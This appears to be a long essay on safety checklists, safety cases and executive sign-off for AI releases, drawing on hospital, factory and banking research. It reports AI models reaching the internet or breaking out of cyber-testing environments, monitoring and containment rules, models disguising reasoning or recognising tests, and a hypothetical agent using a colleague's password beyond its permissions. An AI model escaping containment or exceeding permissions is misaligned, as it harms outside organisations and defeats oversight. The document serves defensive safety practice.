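A team can truthfully tick "red-teaming completed" on a release checklist as soon as the testing ends, whatever the result. It could do so after one afternoon of testing an old version of the model, even if the testers had found a serious way round the safeguards.

A useful checklist item needs a condition, evidence that the condition is met, a person who confirms it, and a consequence if it isn't met. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

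| | Vague version | Version that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Red-teaming completed | Five outside testers spent 200 hours seeking help with cyberattacks from the release version, and no severe bypass remains open |
| Evidence | A tick | The testers' signed report, with the version number, the hours worked and every bypass they found |
| Who confirms | Anyone on the project | The leader of the outside testers |
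| If it fails | Not stated | The release waits until the developer fixes the bypass and the same testers cannot repeat it |

Somebody also has to define "severe" before testing starts, or the project team may be tempted to call an awkward result moderate. Even then, a clean report could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the testers are weak. One way to tell is to plant a known weakness in a separate copy of the model and see whether the testers find it.

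The consequence of failing a check should be worded as carefully as the condition for passing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which it trains models, for about a month in April. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and reinstated them only after fixing them, which is a clear consequence. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A checklist should therefore also specify who may overrule a failed check and what evidence they need.

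In October 2026, three US federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, which include both testable checks and matters of judgment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should confirm that monitors, logs, limits on network access and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart AI agents. An engineer can test each of these. The agencies also recommend that work start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. That is reasonable advice, but it would make a poor checklist item because two executives could look at the same evidence and give different answers.

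### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. Degani and Wiener cite the accident as an example of a missed check before departure. The official inquiry found that the captain had assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

Anthropic similarly assumed that some of its test environments had no internet access. It measures its models' ability to attack computer systems by setting them exercises in closed environments, some of which come from an outside company called Irregular. The models run without the cyber safeguards that customers get, so that Anthropic can learn what the underlying model can do. Without those safeguards, it is especially important that the environments really are closed. Some had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two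 companies that neither had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing past runs. It checked 141,006 of them and reported three incidents that had affected outside organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, because a routine review could have found something later, but the review that did find them began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

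The search was also incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic relied on missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

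Anthropic had assumed that the environments were closed and then, for a while, that its search had covered all the relevant runs. Each assumption needed its own check. To check the search, someone could have compared the list of runs under review with an independent record, such as Irregular's logs or the bills for computing time. A suitable check for the environments might look like this:

**Example – testing whether an environment is closed**

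*Condition:* No machine that the model can use is able to reach the internet.

*Evidence:* In the hour before the run, a script on every machine tries to contact a server the developer controls outside the environment. Every attempt fails, and the server's log shows no contact. The same script succeeds from a machine known to be online, which shows that the script works.

A security engineer at the developer confirms this check with an engineer from the company that built the environment. The people who set up the network do not confirm their own work.

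If the check fails, the run does not start. Staff close the connection, repeat the check, and search all earlier runs in that environment for outside contact.

This check would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem, because the connection was already open. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating the internet access paths beforehand would have helped. The check would not have revealed the previously unknown software flaw behind OpenAI's July breakout, because it only detects connections that are already open.

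By 31 August, Anthropic had concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- By default, run cyber evaluations in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access, and verify this before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
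- Before starting, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
- Confirm that the exercise is possible to solve, since a model that faces a broken task is more likely to look for a way outside it.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access".
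- Monitor the run live, alert a human if it goes beyond its scope, and end the exercise.

If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits. Anthropic has resumed outside testing under these rules and also applies them to its own evaluations.

The rule on phrasing matters because "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false, while an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open. The rule on verification most closely matches the original failure, but Anthropic's published version does not specify who must verify or what record they must keep. A testing company could simply reread the configuration file, which might repeat the mistake, although trying to connect would provide much better evidence.

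### What AI practitioners wanted from a checklist

The best-known study of checklists for AI, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), predates the current generation of models and deals with fairness. Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed practitioners about how their teams handled fairness, then ran workshops in which participants criticised and revised a draft checklist.

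Fairness work in these companies was often improvised and depended on individuals who cared about it. The participants thought a checklist could make this work a normal procedure and give those people something to point to when they raised a concern. But they also worried that teams would treat it as a box-ticking exercise. They wanted support from senior leaders and a list that fitted the way they already worked and that they could adapt to their product. The resulting list covers a product from the first idea through launch to later changes, and many of its items prompt discussion instead of setting a pass mark.

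The study shows what practitioners expected and wanted. It did not compare products built with and without the list, so it cannot show whether the list made anything fairer. The participants had also agreed to spend time on a fairness project, and people less interested in fairness might have been less welcoming of the list.

Such lists often include comparing how well a system works for different groups of people. Madaio and other colleagues later studied this item in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), using interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies. The teams had trouble choosing a measure of performance, deciding which groups to compare, and getting suitable data. Business priorities also led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. A line such as "compare performance across groups" can leave these decisions open, so two teams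 could both tick it after doing very different work.

AI agents make this worse. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, and that several answers may be acceptable. An unchanged agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time. They find no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so teams rely on their own judgement. They also cite research on open-source agent projects, where only about 7–8% of tests covered areas such as security, performance and privacy.

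Their proposals include a deployment checklist and closer attention to the full record of what an agent did, since the final output may look fine even if the agent did something dangerous along the way. They set out a research agenda and do not test whether teams that use the checklist have fewer failures. Until there is an accepted standard, a checklist can require a developer to run the tests it chose, but cannot show whether those tests are enough.

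### Whether checklists suit AI research

There is a serious objection to borrowing checklists from aviation, where more than a century of flying has shown which omissions cause crashes. AI researchers often do not know how their next model will fail, so they can list only the failures they have already seen. If managers impose a list anyway, staff may fill it in to satisfy them, then get used to skipping parts because nothing bad happens. This gradual acceptance of broken rules, called the normalisation of deviance, could leave a company less careful than it was without the list.

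OpenAI's evaluations missed failures that appeared once a few employees used its long-running model. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and argued that the industry has to examine its culture, not just its rules. Zvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to get around a rule will always find a way.

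However, the objection applies much more to predicting a model's behaviour than to checking the conditions in which people test and release it. People can check whether a computer is connected to the internet without a theory of intelligence. Anthropic's failure was much closer to a wrong flap setting on an aircraft than to an unsolved research problem.

A developer can therefore divide the questions before a release into known preconditions and open judgements. A known precondition has an answer that a competent person can establish with evidence agreed beforehand, so it belongs on a checklist. An open judgement is a question on which two honest experts could look at the same evidence and disagree. It needs a safety case, where the developer has to set out its reasoning. The two often come in pairs:

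- Did staff test the version that customers will get? That is a precondition. Whether the tests resemble what customers will do with it is a judgement.
- Does the alarm reach the person on duty? Someone can trigger it and see. Whether the monitors would notice a new kind of misbehaviour is much harder to know.
- Did the red team work the agreed hours? The records can settle that, but they cannot settle how much a more skilled attacker would have found.

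The safety case depends on the checklist. If part of the case is that a model cannot do much damage in testing because the environment is closed, that part no longer holds when the connection test fails. Writing the safety case may also reveal a precondition that nobody had thought to check.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases contain both. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several of the measures could go straight onto a checklist:

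- Keep the records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter.
- Hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning.
- Track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further work.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. It also reports that several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run.

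Other parts require judgement. OpenAI recommends investing heavily in isolated environments and using monitors that catch a high share of bad actions. How much investment is enough and what share is high enough depend on the model and what it could access. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a tick and would need to see the reasoning.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the resulting model. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts the September guidelines are enough but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

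Safety cases can become symbolic too. The UK's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed dangers that a careful study should have caught. A bad assumption is harder to spot in a long argument than in a short list. Dividing the questions in two at least stops a developer from treating a hard judgement as a box to tick, but somebody still has to try to prove the safety case wrong.

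### An illustrative list for one release

The author wrote the following list for an imaginary company that is about to give customers a coding agent its employees already use. Staff do the work beforehand, then confirm all nine lines together the day before the launch decision. The numbers are examples, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| | Condition | Evidence | Who confirms | If it fails |
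|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff tested the exact version that customers will get | Matching digital fingerprints of the model, its instructions and its safeguards in the test report and the release package | A release engineer and a tester | Repeat the affected tests |
| 2 | No closed test environment could reach the internet | A log of failed connection attempts from the hour before each run | A security engineer who did not build the environment | Discard the results and search earlier runs for outside contact |
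| 3 | The test report covers every run | The same list of runs in the report and in the computing records | An analyst from outside the test team | Find and review the missing runs |
| 4 | The company set its pass marks before it saw any results | A dated document that is older than the first result | An internal auditor | Someone who has not seen the results sets new pass marks |
| 5 | No severe bypass of the safeguards remains open | The outside testers' report on the release version | The leader of the outside testers | Fix the bypass and have the same testers try again |
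| 6 | The agent went beyond its permissions in no more than 2 of 1,000 realistic tasks | Separate notes from two people who read the transcripts | A reviewer from outside the model's team | Hold the launch, or remove the tools involved and retest |
| 7 | A serious alert reaches someone who can act within 30 minutes | The timed record of a surprise test alert | The engineer who sent the alert | Fix the alert system and repeat the test |
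| 8 | Staff can withdraw the model from all customers within an hour | The timed record of a drill in the past week | The manager on duty during the drill | No launch until a drill succeeds |
| 9 | The safety case covers this launch | The same users, tools and uses in the safety case and the launch plan | The safety case's lead author and the product manager | Narrow the launch or revise the safety case |

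## What leaders change when they run the checks or sign for them

Each item on the list above has someone to confirm it, such as a security engineer or an internal auditor, but none of them is an executive. An executive can take part in a check by running it, attending it or following up on the findings. They can also sign for the checks, which means vouching that they are complete and taking responsibility for the result.

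When leaders take part in the checks, they learn about the work and change what staff think they want, while signing changes what leaders stand to lose. A company can have one without the other. Researchers have studied taking part mostly in factories and hospitals, and signing mostly in psychology experiments, listed companies and banks. None of the studies below took place at an AI developer. Applying their findings to one assumes that engineers respond to a manager's priorities much as nurses and factory workers do. It also assumes that the manager can judge the work they see, which is less certain. A factory supervisor can easily spot missing safety glasses, but a vice-president may not be able to tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

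### Supervisors who bring up safety

Factory workers often skip safety rules because following them is slower and an accident on any given day is unlikely. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, tried to change this through the workers' supervisors. Zohar used interviews with workers to measure how often each supervisor brought up safety, and gave the supervisors their figures every week. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority.

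*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that safety came up in 9% of supervisors' conversations before they got feedback and in about 58% afterwards. Minor injuries fell in the 18 work groups whose supervisors got feedback and stayed the same in 18 control groups, so a plant-wide event is unlikely to explain the result. The evidence would be stronger if Zohar had assigned the groups randomly, but neither his abstract nor the later account mentions random assignment.

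Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery, a pasta and baked-goods factory, and a dairy, with 556 workers and 49 supervisors in all. Workers filled in short forms about what their supervisor had discussed with them in the past two hours, and observers recorded unsafe behaviour. Supervisors got their results every two weeks for three months. Their managers told them how they compared with their colleagues and set targets with them, and senior managers saw summaries alongside productivity figures. The researchers kept measuring for four more months.

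| | Conversations that touched on safety, before | At the end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour, before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | 20% | Near zero |
| Refinery, canning section | 25% | 65% | 30% | Near zero, though cleaning up spills took longer to improve |
| Baked-goods factory | 54% | 68% | 16% | Near zero |
| Dairy | 15% | Nearly 50% | Higher, by an amount the text does not give | Nearly 30% |

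These three projects had no control groups, so they cannot show cause by themselves. Zohar and Luria point out that unsafe behaviour fell as safety conversations rose, but two things that start changing on the same date will correlate even if neither affects the other. The observers also belonged to the research team.

The dairy's worst result was for a rule that slowed people down. Workers were supposed to keep the doors shut, but anyone driving a forklift then had to stop on both sides of every door, so many people jammed them open. They were still doing so about 40% of the time at the end. An AI developer's slowest checks, such as reading long transcripts, will probably need the most attention from managers.

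*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) provides much better evidence of cause. Zohar and Polachek randomly divided 26 supervisors at a metal-structures manufacturer into two equal groups. Supervisors in one group each had two private 30-to-45-minute sessions, six weeks apart. A graduate student with about an hour's training showed them how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their workers in recent conversations, and the supervisors chose their own targets. The other group got no feedback until the study ended.

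Two outside safety consultants inspected every team before and after, without knowing which supervisors had received feedback. The average score rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of ten in the feedback group and fell from 6.2 to 6.1 in the other group. Because supervisors were randomly assigned to receive feedback, the feedback is the most likely reason for the difference.

However, the study is small and comes from a single company. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it with another, which made the assignment slightly less random. The inspectors scored hazards, but the researchers did not measure injuries. The paper also reports average scores for teamwork messages that are below 1 on a scale that starts at 1. This must be a mistake, though it does not seem to affect the inspection scores.

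Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to discuss safety and production together. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on the schedule and ends with "and work safely" implies that the schedule matters more. Mentioning the specific rule that applies to that day's job is better. At an AI developer, a manager who asks whether the agent will be ready by the 14th could also ask, in the same conversation, which test covers its new browser tool.

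The immediate boss seems to matter most. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, studied how the priority a company gives to safety affects its workers' behaviour. In their statistical model, the company's priority affected behaviour entirely through the priority that workers perceived in their own group, and groups within the same company differed because supervisors had some discretion. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive's speech about safety will affect engineers mainly through what their team leaders do with it.

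### Surgeons who believe in the checklist, and a director who insists on it

In *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance* (Singer, Molina, Li and colleagues, 2016), hospital staff watched 207 operations at ten South Carolina hospitals and scored teamwork and use of the surgical checklist. Teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases.

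When the surgeon believed in the checklist, teams had more of the conversations it is meant to prompt, such as talking through concerns about the case. The surgeon's support had no significant link with procedural checks. This makes sense, since a nurse can confirm a patient's name even if the surgeon seems uninterested, but few people will voice a vague worry to a surgeon who plainly wants to start.

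The study was observational, so it cannot show that the surgeons' attitudes caused the better conversations. Good teams may make surgeons more enthusiastic, and an observer impressed by a surgeon may have scored the whole team generously. If the pattern carries over to AI developers, an executive's attitude would matter more for the open judgements in a safety case than for a connection test that a script can run.

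In *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011), Conley, Singer and colleagues studied how leaders win staff support for the checklist by interviewing surgeons and the people introducing it at five hospitals in Washington State. The checklist worked best where leaders explained why the hospital was using it and showed staff how to use it, adapting their approach as they went. Where leaders did neither, staff grew frustrated and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though the hospital had made it mandatory. Five hospitals are too few to establish a general rule, and people may remember the leadership of a successful project more kindly. Still, the interviews suggest that an order alone may fail because staff can obey it without knowing what a good check looks like.

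An order from a leader can get staff to fill in checklists more completely. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,437 checklists at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. The hospital's director first sent a letter insisting that staff complete the form. Four months later, each department head and head nurse attended a meeting about it, and four months after that, department heads discussed their results in an audit. Average completeness rose from 78% before the letter to 86% after it, 92% after the meetings and 95% after the audit.

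The study had no control group, and other changes over the same period could have contributed. The researchers also measured only whether the form was filled in, usually by a nurse, and nobody compared the answers with what the team had done. After the director's letter, by far the largest increase was in the section for the team's names and signatures, which went from 71% to 100% complete. The section that staff should go through before the patient leaves the operating room went only from 70% to 75%.

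### Executives who walk the floor

Many hospitals send executives onto the wards to ask staff what might harm a patient. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) tested these "walk rounds" at a Houston hospital by randomly assigning 11 units to have them and 12 to go without. An executive visited each unit in the first group three times, about four weeks apart. The executives asked about recent near misses and promised not to hold anyone accountable for revealing an error.

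Afterwards, nurses in the units with walk rounds scored 78.3 out of 100 on a survey of attitudes to safety, and nurses in the other units scored 77.9. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Nurses who attended the rounds scored 81.0, against 74.9 for nurses in the control units who had not been to one, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that the rounds helped those who attended. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial randomly assigned units to have rounds but didn't randomly assign nurses to attend them. The visits took place during the day, so the comparison is partly between day staff and night staff. With only 23 units, though, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

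A larger experiment had a worse result. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly chose 24 of 92 US hospitals to run an 18-month programme, and 20 completed it. Senior managers, often including the chief executive, watched a unit's staff at work, held open meetings about safety, and then met the unit's manager and some of its staff to decide what to fix. Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving on a five-point scale before and after the programme.

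The researchers compared 56 work areas that had the programme with 138 that did not. The programme lowered nurses' ratings by an average of 0.17 points. The drop was small, but managers had put a good deal of time into trying to raise the ratings. Hospitals were randomly assigned to run the programme, so the design can show cause, though many hospitals dropped out and the outcome was the nurses' opinion. The hospitals would not share their data on safety incidents.

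The areas that did gain tended to be those where staff solved a larger share of easy problems, or where a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems got solved. In one hospital, staff had been keeping gowns and gloves on patients' bedside tables, so the hospital bought carts to hold them. Fixing the most serious problems had no clear link with better ratings. These findings are correlations, because each hospital chose which problems to tackle, and the finding about easy problems is based on only 24 work areas.

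The average work area raised 19 problems and acted on 11. Nurses may therefore have told a chief executive about a hazard and seen nothing happen, which could well have left them more cynical than if nobody had asked. The Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* quotes Tucker and Singer's advice to act on known problems and get better at solving them before collecting more reports.

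An executive at an AI developer who starts attending safety reviews should bring enough authority and engineering time to fix some problems within days, and should tell staff plainly which ones will take longer. Executives should not fix only the easy problems, because a way around a model's cyberattack safeguards is urgent however hard it is to close.

Walk rounds can look more effective in studies without a control group. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) compared staff surveys from 2023 and 2025 at a Saudi hospital that began formal rounds in January 2025. The share of positive answers rose from 69% to 79%. But the hospital had also gone through accreditation and run another safety programme between the surveys, and nearly twice as many staff answered the second one. The researchers say they could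 not isolate the effect of the rounds. The hospital received more incident reports over the year, but a larger share of staff said they had reported nothing.

The contrast between the supervisors in Zohar's studies and the executives on walk rounds probably reflects how involved they were in the work. The supervisors spoke to their workers every day, controlled much of what happened next, and found out how they were doing, while the Houston executives visited three times. An occasional visit is a weak substitute for a manager who keeps returning to the same problem, though that doesn't mean senior people should stay away.

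### Explaining a decision and answering for its result

A signature makes the signer accountable. They may have to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability).

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and question themselves if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed what it wants to hear. People who learn that they must explain themselves only after committing to a view tend to defend it instead.

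An executive who signs on launch day fails to meet several of these conditions. By then the company has usually announced or at least planned a date, and everybody knows which answer the chief executive hopes for.

Outcome accountability can also make it harder to abandon a failing project. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students decide how much more money to give a product that had already disappointed. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision gave less than those who expected to be judged on the result. An AI executive who has spent a year and a lot of computing power on a model is in a similar position, though with far more at stake.

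Later findings are more favorable to outcome accountability. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Those held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning. Process accountability did more to help people share what they knew, and combining the two kept some of each benefit.

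However, the forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right. AI developers have far fewer results to learn from and get them more slowly. If a company judges its executives only by results, it will reward some who were careless and lucky. So companies should probably give process accountability more weight for releases, and use results to check whether the process works.

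Where people sign a form has turned out to matter much less than some researchers thought. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people gave more honest answers if they signed at the top, before filling in the form. Their evidence included an experiment with customers of a car insurer. Some government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020, the same five researchers and two colleagues found no effect in six studies with more than 5,000 participants. In 2021, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The supposed mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, unlike the distances people really drive. The journal retracted the paper that year. Moving the signature to the top of a developer's release form probably won't make people's answers more honest.

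### Chief executives who certify the accounts

The United States has required executives to sign for their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls over financial reporting. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

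Researchers disagree about how much investors cared. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no unusual movement in share prices when large companies first certified their accounts or failed to do so. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found a small rise for bank holding companies, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to read. These studies measure whether investors learned anything new from a signature, so they cannot show whether signing made the accounts more accurate.

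Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting choices but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to pull sales forward. The law contained many other reforms, and the accounting scandals had frightened companies, so we can't attribute the change to certification alone. Still, it suggests that if an AI executive has to sign for every "major release", some teams will label their releases minor to avoid the sign-off.

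Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. Five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in a large accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of all charges. Whatever Scrushy knew, the case shows a weakness in any penalty that depends on knowledge, which is that executives may be safer if they read less. Many companies also ask junior managers to sign their own statements before the chief executive signs. This can shift responsibility to people who know the facts, but it can also mean that each person who signs is relying on the one below.

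### Named managers in British banks

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for what. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who didn't know about the problem can still be penalised if a reasonable manager would have asked about it.

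The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. The great majority of firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in 2019 that senior managers took the rules seriously, but that many firms could not explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. Both reviews relied heavily on what banks told their own regulators, and neither had a comparison group, so they show that managers noticed the regime but not that banks became safer.

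One banking case closely resembles a model release. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly and locked many of them out of their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. An AI executive who accepts a testing company's word that an environment is closed would be making much the same mistake. However, the fine came five years after the failure, which is a long delay.

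Personal liability can also make bad news less welcome. A manager who may have to answer for a problem has reason to want it solved, but also to want it kept out of writing. Research in nursing units suggests that staff tend to report fewer errors to leaders they fear. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the whistleblower behind an anonymous letter about an employee Staley had helped to recruit. Personal accountability had not deterred him, but it did give the regulators a way to punish him.

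A developer that makes executives sign should therefore protect the people who bring them problems. One way is to penalise executives for hiding or ignoring reported problems, but never merely because staff reported many of them.

### When one person owns the launch date and the safety decision

All seven astronauts aboard the space shuttle *Challenger* died shortly after its launch in January 1986. On a call the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait because the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA's managers objected. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. Its senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a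 vice-president in Utah signed it instead.

McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch, because someone else could sign instead. The people who overruled the engineers also had a large customer to please. Requiring a signature offers little protection if the company can ask someone more willing to sign, or if the signer has more to gain from going ahead than from stopping.

The same conflict arises at OpenAI and Anthropic. At both companies, the chief executive is responsible for commercial success and also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though at Anthropic the chief executive makes that decision jointly with one other officer.

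There is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive. Somebody has to weigh safety against everything else, and a safety officer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for launches may refuse too often. A chief executive also cannot blame the choice on another department. OpenAI's chief executive had the final say when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the arrangement does not always lead to a launch.

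The chief executive may be the right person to decide whether a risk is worth taking, but is a bad choice to decide whether the checks have passed. Companies already make this distinction with their accounts, which the chief executive signs but an outside auditor also has to examine. A developer could do the same by giving the power to declare a check failed to someone whose pay and job do not depend on the launch date. The chief executive could still go ahead where the rules allow it, but would have to write down why before anyone knows how the launch turns out, and the check would stay on the record as failed.

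### Two vice-presidents and the same weekly check

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent in six weeks. Its employees already use the agent, and each week the safety team checks 1,000 of their tasks for cases in which it went beyond its permissions. The limit is two such cases. This week, automatic monitors flagged 14 tasks. Reviewers decided that two were real and dismissed the other 12 as false alarms. A surprise test alert took 50 minutes to reach the engineer on duty, against a limit of 30. The team has also been waiting three weeks for another department to remove the agent's access to a store of shared passwords.

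**Paul signs a summary.** On Thursday he receives one page that gives the result as "2 in 1,000, within limit", describes the alert system as working, and lists the password problem as "in progress". Nobody has lied to him, since the alert did eventually arrive and the other department did promise to help. He reads the page in two minutes, signs it and returns to the launch plan. If the agent later misuses a password, he will have to answer for it, but signing will not have helped him prevent it. After a scare, he would most likely ask four team leaders to sign as well.

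Ana is responsible for the check and spends 45 minutes on it with the reviewers every Tuesday. A script picks five of the 12 dismissed cases at random, and the reviewers explain each one to her with the transcript open. In the fourth, the agent had found a colleague's password in a file and used it to finish the job. The reviewer had dismissed the case because the employee was happy with the result. The team now counts three real cases, which is over the limit, so the agent loses access to the tool involved until it passes a new test.

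Ana then asks about the slow alert. It went to an old phone number, so an engineer corrects the number that afternoon and sends another test. The password store is harder to fix because the team leader has no authority over the department that runs it. Ana does, or can reach someone who does. She calls the department's director during the meeting, gets a date for the fix, and puts her own name beside the action. Next Tuesday's meeting starts with these two items, so the people who raised them find out what happened. When she meets the product manager on Wednesday, she discusses the launch date and the extra test together.

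If one of 12 cases is misjudged, her random sample of five has a 42% chance of including it. If that happened every week, she would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one misjudged case within three weeks. Her sampling is good enough to show that the reviewers have a problem, but it would miss too many cases to serve as the final check. After this week, the company should have a second reviewer read every dismissed case.

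The leader could also do harm. If she humiliates the reviewer over a mistake, the team will learn to prepare more convincing explanations, so she treats the mistake as a gap in the instructions and has the team add an example. If her bonus depends on the launch, she has a reason to accept a weak explanation, so the script selects the cases and a reviewer from outside the team confirms the final count.

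Ana also signs a statement, but hers is about what she did: she read five named transcripts on Tuesday, the team reversed one decision, and two actions are open with dates. An internal auditor can compare that with the access log, whereas anyone reading Paul's page can establish only that he signed it.

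## Turning checks into routine without losing attention

Ana's weekly check works only if she holds the meeting every Tuesday and reads the transcripts carefully. Habit will help her turn up, but it may also make her careless, because after forty weeks of good explanations she will expect the next one to be good too. A company wants its checks to start without anyone having to remember them, and the person checking to look as closely at the hundredth case as at the first.

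Almost all the research on making checks routine without losing attention comes from outside AI. It includes studies of how people in high-reliability organizations keep paying attention to dangerous work, and studies of how actions come to need less attention as they become habits.

### What high-reliability organisations are supposed to do

Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that the Berkeley group began its work because organisations seemed to have caused, at least in part, a growing number of disasters, such as the collapse of a hotel walkway in 1981. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined the group. Its early studies described the conditions in which reliable organisations worked. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, asked what people in these organisations did from moment to moment that kept small errors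 from growing into disasters. They picked out five processes:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. When a sailor reported that he had lost a tool, his report grounded all the aircraft, and he received a commendation for it.
- Reluctance to simplify. Staff distrust labels that make a problem sound familiar. NASA did the opposite before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. According to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online essay, people classed the damage to the shuttle as a "tile problem", which made it sound like routine maintenance.
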